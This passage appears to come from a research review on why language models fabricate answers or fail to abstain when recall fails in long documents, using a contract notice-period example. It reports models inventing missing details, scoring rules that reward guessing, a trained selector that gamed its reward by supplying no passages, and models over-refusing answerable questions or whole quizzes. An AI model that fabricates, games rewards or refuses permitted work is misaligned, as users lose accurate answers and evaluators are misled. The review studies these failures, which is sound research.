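The parts that favour answering seem to carry most of the information about whether a question has an answer. Removing them made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, while removing the parts that favour abstention had little effect. An unanswerable question may therefore mostly weaken the push to answer, without producing a distinct signal that something is missing. That would also explain why Kazei found no marker for confabulation.

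Some of the information also never reaches the final scores. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. So in these models, part of the trace is outweighed and part is unused. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a missed notice clause.

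Models that reason before answering still often fail to say when information is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five such models 1,000 mathematics problems that were unanswerable, for example because a condition was missing. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but most of them failed to abstain on more than half of the problems. One problem omitted a handling charge needed for the answer, and a model fabricated a detail in the strict sense by assuming the charge was $9.99 and calculating an answer from it.

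By the end of the reasoning, probes usually distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, the models sometimes abstained correctly on problems where they would not otherwise have abstained, and could often explain what was wrong with the problem. When allowed to continue, they either resumed looking for a solution or invented the missing information.

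Next, the researchers monitored the internal signal and intervened to encourage abstention. On a test set, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, and the strongest model's from 54% to 78%. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1 to 1.5 points. The signal was therefore accurate enough to act on, although the monitoring software acted on it rather than the model. Kazei's warning about dates applies here too, because a problem with a deleted condition may read oddly, and a probe could partly be detecting the edit.

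### Whether models act on their confidence

The strongest evidence that models use an internal signal when deciding whether to abstain comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. In the first round, the models had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer. In the second round, the researchers added an option to abstain.

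Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of a question's wording and subject, or of how easily a search could find relevant information. For questions of equal difficulty, the relationship was roughly

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C-T)/\tau}}$$

where $C$ is the model's confidence, $T$ is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, and $\tau$ determines how gradual the change is.

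Kumaran and colleagues then changed Gemma 3 27B's internal state directly. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. These changes were only 1.5% to 6% of the size of the model's internal state, compared with about 200% in the experiment on known names, so they are much less likely to have caused unnatural behaviour. But the researchers derived them by comparing questions on which the model was close to abstaining with questions on which it was not. The changes may therefore have affected the tendency to abstain directly, as well as through confidence. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results don't show how a model that rarely abstains uses its confidence.

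Even a model that always acted on its confidence could report the wrong notice period. Suppose $T$ is 0.4, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the model's confidence before it starts to answer equals the probabilities in the earlier example of the notice and breach clauses.

| Situation | Leading answer | Confidence | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice clause is recalled | "90" | 94% | under 1% |
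| The notice clause is missed | "30" | 73% | 4% |
| The notice clause is missed and there is no breach clause | "30" | 49% | 29% |

The breach clause keeps confidence high even though the model has missed the right clause. This kind of confidence measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the others, and a wrong passage can make it favor an answer just as the right passage can. Confidence should therefore be better at catching figures that appear nowhere in the text than real figures taken from another clause.

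Kumaran and colleagues also found that the confidence the model stated in words improved predictions of abstention when added to the probabilities, although it was worse than them at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also decoded the model's state before it answered, and the results suggest that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal. That signal might include whether the model found the right clause, but their study can't show this because its questions came without documents.

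### What longer inputs show

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to the supply contract. They gave three open models either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 Wikipedia passages, following the 2023 experiments on position. For each layer, they trained a probe on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict where the relevant item was.

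With the identifiers, the best layer revealed the right location almost every time, even when the model gave a wrong value or said the pair wasn't there. With the passages, the best probe was also more accurate than the model at every position. The 30 passages total only about 4,300 tokens, or 11 pages of the contract, which is long only compared with the single questions in most of the other studies.

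Models needed more layers to locate an item in the middle of the text. In further tests with up to 50 passages, they were less accurate at positions where the location became readable only in later layers. Locating an item late may leave a model too few layers to use the information. But a fact's position could also separately affect accuracy and how late its location becomes readable, so the correlation does not prove this.

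Lu and colleagues call their result "know but don't tell", but note that a model may locate a document and still be unable to cite from it. Their probe detects where the fact is, but doesn't test whether the model has registered a failure. If the location of the notice clause reaches the end of the prompt but the "90" does not, the model's internal state may be closer to its state after successful recall than to its state when the contract has no such clause, and little would then trigger abstention. However, the models sometimes answered that nothing was there even when a probe could locate the item, so locating a fact does not always prevent abstention.

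None of these studies trained a probe to separate missed facts from recalled ones in a text as long as the contract. Such an experiment would need to control for length and position, because models miss more facts in long texts and at certain positions, and a probe could score well by detecting either one instead of failure. If a signal remained, researchers could copy its natural values between missed and recalled facts, as Che and Li did for names, to test whether the answer depends on it.

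There is a similar gap in research on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. No study discussed here varies only the length of the text and measures how calibration changes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to suggesting what would happen, although it did not test long texts. It measures overconfidence as

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

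On a task with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence rose as the task got harder, because the models did not lower their reported confidence enough. If length has the same effect, a model might be right 98% of the time in short texts and 70% in long ones, while its confidence falls only from 98% to 90%. It would be overconfident by 20 points in the long texts and would rarely abstain.

Agents are overconfident during long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), their average stated confidence was 77% halfway through a task and 65% at the end, but they succeeded in only 31% of tasks. The context grows as an agent works, but a task can fail for many reasons other than poor recall.

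*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It used internal signals to estimate how reliable a model's answers about documents were. For all three models tested, the estimates were least useful on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, to 38.5 from at least 54 on two other sets of questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The paper attributes this to Mistral's 32,000-token window, which 13.3% of the NarrativeQA inputs exceeded. If length is the cause, internal signs of failure become less reliable in long texts, where they are most needed. But the sets also differ in subject and type of question, so a fair test would use the same questions about the same story at several lengths.

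## Whether rewarding or requesting abstention prevents these errors

Even if a model's internal state differs when recall fails, the model may not abstain unless developers reward abstention in training or users ask for it in the prompt. Both approaches work against guessing, which most tests encourage.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave a little, but possibly less than it gave for an answer with factual errors.

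*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports how two OpenAI models answered 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the other 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

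Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading applies here, though their explanation of errors from facts that are rare in the training data has little bearing on a clause in a contract. They point out that the grading argument also applies to models that search documents, since guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing convincing. RULER, for example, gives zero to both an invented number and "not stated". OOLONG encourages guessing more by giving partial credit for near misses, so GPT-5.2's many refusals lost it points that rough guesses might have earned.

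### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

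This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls such penalties "a straightforward fix".

The fix depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Suppose $t$ is 0.75 and a model is 95% confident that the notice period is 30 days. By its own estimate, answering will score an average of $(0.95-0.75)/0.25 = 0.80$, so it should answer. But if its recall is so poor at this length that such answers are right only 60% of the time, their true average is $(0.60-0.75)/0.25 = -0.60$, while abstaining scores 0. The model follows the rule and still loses points because its confidence did not fall when its recall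 got worse.

A higher threshold doesn't solve this. To stop the model from answering at 95% confidence, $t$ would have to be at least 0.95, which means a penalty of at least 19 points. The model would then also decline every fact it had recalled correctly with the same confidence.

### What penalties in training could add

One reply to this objection is that training can change the model's internal signals of failed recall. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can only apply it using the signals it already has. Penalizing fabrication during training could strengthen a weak signal or create a new one.

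Suppose a model recalls 70% of the facts in a long text and gives a wrong answer whenever it misses one. The table gives its average score under three policies.

| Policy | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Abstain on every question | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only when recall has worked | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model gains nothing by detecting failed recall unless wrong answers are penalized. With the penalty, in a long text where the model recalls 70% of the facts, abstaining only when recall fails scores 0.70 points per question more than the next best policy. But if the model can't learn to tell failed recall from successful recall, its best policy in long texts is to abstain on every question, including the 70% it could answer correctly. In a short text where it recalls 90% of the facts, its best policy is to answer every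 question, which averages 0.60 points. The penalty would then produce a model that answers too readily in short texts and abstains in long ones, and still can't detect failed recall.

Developers can apply such penalties through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), they mostly train search agents with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. In the common method it describes, software compares the attempts at one question with each other, typically by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Take eight attempts at the notice-period question by a model that has missed the clause:

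| Attempts | Relative score, no penalty | Relative score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One lucky "90" | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Three wrong figures | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Four abstentions | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong figures, training discourages abstentions as much as wrong figures. Adding the penalty makes abstentions more likely, but training still reinforces lucky guesses.

### Results from training

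On short inputs, training makes models abstain more when they should. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model and found that abstention on unanswerable questions improved far more than accuracy on answerable ones changed. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward and did not harm other tasks. It also found that models could learn to avoid hallucinations by putting less information in their answers. A summary of the supply contract would then contain fewer invented terms but omit more real ones, and omissions are harder to spot.

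*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to judge whether a handful of retrieved passages contained enough evidence to answer a question. Half of the questions came with the supporting passage, and the rest had a distractor in its place. The model had to either quote the evidence and answer, or warn that the evidence was lacking. It received 0.5 points for a valid format, 1 more for the right decision, and further points for the right quotation and answer. With about 2,000 annotated examples, the four-billion-parameter model achieved better overall accuracy than much larger models. However, unanswerable questions like these are a poor substitute for missed facts, because the evidence is absent from the context and not overlooked by the model.

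This scheme rewards abstention when the fact is absent, but it also rewards fabrication when the passage is there and the model misses it. If the model claims that the evidence is sufficient, quotes the wrong clause and gives a wrong figure, it still earns at least 1.5 points, because answering was the right decision. If it reports that it has found no sufficient evidence, it earns 0.5. That may be tolerable with a few short passages, where a model should rarely miss anything, but with an 80,000-token contract it could teach the model to fabricate details instead of abstaining.

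The main result on long inputs comes from training that rewards recall, with no reward for abstention. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, used 46,000 questions about books, papers and code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. When they rewarded only the final answer, the models soon stopped getting better at finding the relevant passages. The paper explains why with a bound on the learning signal for choosing a needed passage $j$:

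$$\text{signal} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j \times P(\text{the passages that make } j \text{ useful are already chosen})$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model chooses the passage, and $\bar\delta_j$ is the most the passage can add to the reward. Suppose an answer needs four clauses together, and the model picks each independently with 20% probability. It picks the other three together only 0.8% of the time, so the signal for the fourth almost vanishes. Chen, Shieh and Bing therefore had the model list the passages it was using before it answered, and rewarded it for listing the right ones. In the four-clause example, this reward gives a signal about 125 times as strong as the bound, if both rewards have the same weight. After this training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 88.9 on RULER's question-answering tasks, up from 73.2.

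A penalty for wrong answers is also a reward based only on the outcome, so it probably has the same weakness. If nearly every attempt at a hard question is wrong, the quickest way to a better score is to stop answering. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports an extreme case at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Software was trained to choose which passages a Llama model read, and was rewarded when the model correctly refused questions whose answers were absent. The software quickly learned to supply almost no passages, so the model could only refuse. Every question in that training task was unanswerable, and mixing in answerable ones would have made this strategy score worse.

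None of these studies penalised wrong answers in training on long inputs and then measured separately how often the model invented an answer and how often it abstained when it missed a fact. The reply to the objection is plausible, but it is untested in the case that matters most. A fair test would include answerable questions that the model sometimes misses, and would reward an honest "I could not find it" more than a wrong figure but less than the right one.

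### Stating the rule in the prompt

Users can't retrain a model, but they can tell it the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues did this with four leading models, using the same 4,326 questions. The prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. The table gives average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point. In the last column, the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed.

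| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and comparing answers helped further. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores when answers weren't compared, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. This is the failing case described above, observed in real models, although the questions tested parametric knowledge and included no documents.

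Comparing two answers would catch some invented notice periods. In the earlier illustration, a model that had recalled the clause gave "90" with a probability of 94%, so two independent answers would agree about 89% of the time. If the model missed the clause and there was no breach clause to mislead it, they would agree about 37% of the time. With the breach clause present, they would agree 57% of the time, nearly always on "30". The check is therefore better at catching figures with no source than real figures taken from the wrong clause.

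Smaller models hardly respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters, taken from successive stages of their training. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

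| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of wording raised abstention by about 70 points, while changing the penalty for errors made almost no difference. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the penalty increased. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. At a threshold of 0.75 without the line, all 12 models scored worse than a model that always abstains.

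Poor confidence estimates are only part of the problem. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Moon also cites a result from Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a much larger model, erred in the other direction, abstaining on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

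Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and withheld answers below the threshold. At $t = 0.5$ this let through 46% of answers and clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon applied a conversion based on one set of questions to a harder set, the result at $t = 0.75$ was worse than always abstaining. Calibrating a model on short documents and then giving it a 200-page contract might well cause the same problem.

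Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Training on examples at four thresholds produced a more sensible pattern. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" undid the training in both versions. At a threshold of 0.75, it raised the share of questions answered by the version trained on two thresholds from 1% to at least 93%. This makes it more likely that Roig's instruction to reply with only a number contributed to the high fabrication rates in that study.

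### Payoffs, confidence and a plain request

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used one prompt to ask the model for its confidence, announce payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and give principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence $p$ satisfies $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$. They then forced the model to guess wherever it had abstained, to see which correct answers it had withheld.

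The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on questions about mostly obscure facts. We calculated the last column by applying the I-CALM prompt's payoffs to the published rates, although no other prompt mentioned them.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Correct answers kept | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% | −0.05 |
| Prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% | 0.45 |
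| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% | 0.34 |

Zong and colleagues consider the plain request impractical because it withholds so many correct answers. Their case is strong for Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of questions when given the same request. But for GPT-5 mini, the plain request had the highest payoff under their own rule, and I-CALM scored below the 0.40 that always abstaining would receive. Which method is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. A manager who can look up a missing notice period in a minute may prefer the plain request, but someone who needs most of the thirty entries in a summary may not.

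A strict instruction can also stop a model from using any of its parametric knowledge. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages, and to reply "Not enough information" if it couldn't. When the passages were irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When it was given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time. By the definition used here, abstaining was always right because the text didn't contain the answer.

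This was an easy case for abstention because there were only three passages, all off topic, with nothing that could pass for the answer. When Fasolino altered the facts in relevant passages, the model sometimes repeated the false value, and 58% of those answers also included an abstention. An answer can therefore include a phrase such as "not enough information" and still contain false details.

### "Don't make it up" in long texts

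Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested simply asking models to abstain, using texts up to the length of each model's context window. They inserted a paragraph of made-up facts into summarised versions of Balzac's novels, and varied the length of the text and the position of the paragraph in ten steps each. For each of the 100 combinations, every model answered 30 questions under each of two prompts. Ten questions asked for stated facts, ten required an inference, and ten concerned things the story did not mention. The researchers call the score on these last ten questions faithfulness, so 100% means no fabrication.

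The standard prompt told the model that if the story didn't state an answer, it should give the most logical one it could clearly infer. The second prompt added that if the information was neither stated nor implied, the model should answer "Not mentioned in the text or story", and it ended its warning with "Don't make it up." The second prompt therefore both prohibited fabrication and gave the model a set phrase for abstaining, and Moon's results suggest that the set phrase matters a great deal.

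| Model | Longest text (tokens) | Faithfulness, all lengths | Stated facts recalled, all lengths | Stated facts recalled, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 99% → 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 89% → 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 68% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 99% → 97% |

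The figure before each arrow is for the standard prompt. GPT-5-mini invented much less with the warning, but in the longest text its recall of stated facts fell by 17 points and its score on inferences fell from 88% to 68%. DeepSeek gained some faithfulness with almost no loss, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Claude Haiku barely changed, even though it was missing about a third of the stated facts at full length and had the most room to improve. Either the warning had no effect on how it handled a failed recall, or it turned some wrong answers into abstentions without changing the score. The scores don't distinguish these possibilities, because wrong answers and refusals both received zero.

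Whether the warning is worthwhile for GPT-5-mini depends on how many questions have answers in the text. In the longest text, the warning raised the model's faithfulness from 73% to 90% and lowered its recall by the same 17 points. If 90 of a manager's 100 questions have answers in the contract, the warning prevents about 1.7 fabrications and loses about 15 correct answers. Under the scoring rule above, it then raises the score only if the penalty for a fabrication is more than 9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. If half of the questions have no answer in the text, the penalty only has to be more than 1 point. The warning probably does somewhat better than this, since some of the refusals must have replaced wrong answers about stated facts.

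The loss at full length comes from ten quizzes per prompt, one for each depth. If the model replied "not mentioned" to every question in two of them, the average would fall by about as much as it did with the warning. GPT-5-mini sometimes seems to refuse whole quizzes. In a second experiment, three of its nine quizzes with the warning scored 0% on stated facts, 0% on inferences and 100% on faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this pattern "Faithfulness Masking" because the perfect faithfulness score hides the refusals.

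### Do scattered facts cause a collapse?

The second experiment scattered ten facts through the longest text in nine different patterns. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili conclude that models' performance collapses when evidence is dispersed. But in their most dramatic case, GPT-5-mini with the standard prompt recalled all ten facts when they were spread evenly and none when most of them were clustered in the middle.

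The paper supports the claim with a statistical test that compares a perfect score of ten with a score of zero, and puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about one in 90,000. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent. But the model answered all 30 questions in a single response, so one blanket refusal would have produced all ten failures. The 100% faithfulness score in the failed quiz fits that explanation. Each combination of pattern and prompt had only one quiz, so nobody can tell whether the clustering caused the refusal.

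The evidence better supports a milder version of the claim. Averaged over the nine patterns with the standard prompt, Gemini recalled 99% of the facts when they were all in one paragraph and 81% when they were scattered through an equally long text. Claude Haiku fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5-mini from 89% to 72%, while DeepSeek stayed at about 98%. When the facts are in one paragraph, a model that finds one has probably found the other nine, but it has to search for each scattered fact separately.

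## Making the search for evidence a separate step

A model asked about the notice period normally looks for the clause and writes its answer in a single step, even when warned not to invent anything. Some methods instead have the model first establish whether the text contains the answer, and only then write one. In a simple version, the model copies out the relevant passages before it solves the problem. Stricter versions require it to judge the evidence or provide a quotation that software can check.

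### Is there enough evidence to answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a definition of sufficiency that later studies build on. A text is sufficient for a question if the information in it supports some plausible answer. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can run it before a model replies. The text also doesn't have to be true. A contract that misprints the notice period as 9 days is still sufficient for a question about that period, but a contract that gives two conflicting periods and no way to choose between them is not.

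Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. It was right on 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples, and the published rates imply that it marked four sufficient texts as insufficient and four insufficient texts as sufficient. Suppose the contract answers 90 of a manager's 100 questions, and the model abstains whenever the rater finds the text insufficient. At those error rates, the model would abstain on about nine of the ten unanswerable questions and about six of the 90 answerable ones.

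The researchers then compared models' answers to questions with sufficient and insufficient text, using at most 6,000 tokens, or 15 pages of the contract. With insufficient text, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than the others. Having some text also made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them.

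Models were still right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text, partly from parametric knowledge and partly by guessing between a few options. Abstaining on all of these would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bC + cS)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's stated or estimated confidence, $S$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, and the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from questions with known answers. The system withholds an answer when this probability is too high. Using both $C$ and $S$ raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. But for Gemma 27B on one set of multi-step questions, the best value of $c$ was zero, so the sufficiency verdict added nothing.

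This method works much better when a fact is absent from the text than when the model misses it. If the notice clause is on page 100, the contract is sufficient however badly the model recalls it. A perfect rater would return $S = 1$, which would make the system more likely to release an invented "60 days". The rater can prevent that error only by missing the clause too, and then the manager gets a false denial. The combined method used a rater that takes less compute but has a further weakness. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time and calls the text sufficient if any one piece is, so it could reject a contract that gives the period in a schedule and the rule for applying it in a clause 80 pages earlier.

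### Newer models on the same question

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and altered the text or the question, for example by removing a needed fact or adding a contradiction. More than 30 models had to either answer or return a code naming the defect. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, returning the right code for 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models abstained, because a refusal with the wrong code counted as an error.

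GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions contained slight defects that a careful reader could resolve, so this refusal rate would probably be lower on clean text.

All of these models are now old, but *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) finds that leading models still abstain poorly when a question lacks information they need. Reinforcement learning made models better at noticing the missing information and at abstaining, but they still noticed it more often than they abstained. A separate check for evidence therefore helps only if its result is used to decide whether to answer.

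*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes Certify, a search system that uses logical rules to decide whether the facts it has collected establish an answer. Its tests pair each answerable question with an unanswerable twin. Adding a check on the people and things that a question concerns cut the share of unanswerable twins that Certify answered from 20.6% to 8.2% on one set of questions and from 13.2% to 7.6% on another. The rules were about as accurate as asking Gemini to decide, and they didn't need the extra model call. On two of the sets, nine of eleven other methods scored below 50, the score a system would get by abstaining every time. That comparison depends on half of the questions being unanswerable, and a manager who has the right contract would rarely ask so many unanswerable questions.

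### "Answer" or "abstain" as a field of its own

Once a model has written "The notice period is", it is very unlikely to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, avoided this problem by making three small models fill in a form with a field that could contain only "answer" or "abstain". Abstention then competed with one alternative instead of every plausible number.

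The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and saw the same questions with four kinds of text, each made up of five passages:

- full evidence: only passages that contain the answer;
- partial evidence: three such passages and two distractors;
- missing evidence: five distractors;
- misleading evidence: four distractors and a passage edited to give a wrong answer.

In one edited passage, the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" became Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

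When the evidence was missing and the prompt told the models to abstain if they lacked information, they answered at most 1% of the questions, even though the distractors were passages that a search program had ranked highly for the question. Explicitly giving models the option to abstain can therefore keep them from answering based on passages that seem relevant but lack the evidence, at least in a short text.

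The "partial" text still contained all the evidence, because each question had only one or two passages with evidence and Setiawan repeated them to fill the slots. The models answered 79.0% of these questions, almost the same share as with full evidence. But they abstained on 8.7% of the questions they had answered correctly with full evidence, so the two distractors did make them withhold some right answers.

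Misleading text caused far more trouble. The table shows averages across the three models and two sets of questions. Its last column includes only questions that the model had answered correctly when it had full evidence and was told to abstain if it lacked information.

| Method | Answered with misleading evidence | Answered with full evidence | Correct answers lost with partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
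| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Told to abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Compared with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Passages checked against an answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The explicit choice fails here because it only tests whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, and a model should judge the edited passage sufficient because it does contain an answer. Reasoning for longer about sufficiency hardly helps. To detect the edit, a model needs something outside the text to compare it with. The last two methods used the model's own memory, which blocked most of the misleading answers but also discarded about half of the correct ones in the partial condition. Memory would be useless for the supply contract, since no model has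 learned from training what these two companies agreed.

"Anne Archer" isn't a fabricated detail by the definition used here, because the text supports it. The model correctly recalled a passage that was wrong. The nearest equivalent in the contract is a superseded clause that nobody deleted. But when the models had been told to abstain, only 63% of their answers to misleading text gave the planted name, and 3% gave the true one. The remaining third were wrong in some other way. The same models had almost never answered when the evidence was missing, so a convincing passage seems to have made them decide to answer, even though they sometimes then failed to copy the name from it. The same could happen with a long contract if it contains enough about notice for the model to decide to answer, but the model recalls the clause too weakly to give the 90 days.

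### Strengthening recall itself

Judging the evidence cannot recover a clause the model missed. Two methods try to recover missed clauses by using retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy facts from the text into the answer. Both compare a model with a copy of itself in which those heads are masked.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, make the comparison while the model is answering. For each new token, they run both versions and adjust the probabilities:

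$$p(\text{token}) \propto \frac{p_{\text{normal}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

A token's score rises if the normal model gives it a higher probability than the masked copy does, since the difference presumably came from the text. The strength of the adjustment, $\alpha$, is the entropy of the normal model's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread across tokens.

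Suppose the model has only faintly recalled the notice clause. With the illustrative probabilities below, the entropy is about 1, and the adjustment makes "90" clearly the most likely option.

| Next token | Normal model | Masked copy | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90" | 40% | 10% | 79% |
| "30" | 48% | 73% | 16% |
| "60" | 10% | 16% | 3% |
| "not" | 2% | 1% | 2% |

If the retrieval heads have found nothing, the normal model and the masked copy give the same probabilities, so the adjustment has no effect and the model still answers "30". If the heads have copied the "30" from the breach clause, the normal model gives it a higher probability than the masked copy does, and the adjustment makes the mistake more likely. DeCoRe should therefore help when the heads have faintly picked up the right passage, but not when they have missed it or copied from the wrong one.

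DeCoRe slightly improved Llama 3 8B's score on ordinary questions with one supporting passage, from 69.7% to 70.7%. The score rose more, from 60.6% to 66.1%, on a test that replaces the answer in the passage with a different name, so that the model has to follow the text rather than its memory. A rival method that uses a copy of the model with no passage reached 74.2% on that test. DeCoRe also slightly lowered the same model's score for following instructions, from 70.2% to 68.4%. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because a second version of the model has to run for every token.

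Ma and Okazaki moved the comparison into training, so answering takes no extra computation. Their method, RetMask, gives each request to the normal model and to the masked copy, then trains the model to prefer its normal response over the masked copy's. It needs no human judgements, and the requests can be short. The training data averaged 64 tokens per request and 495 per response.

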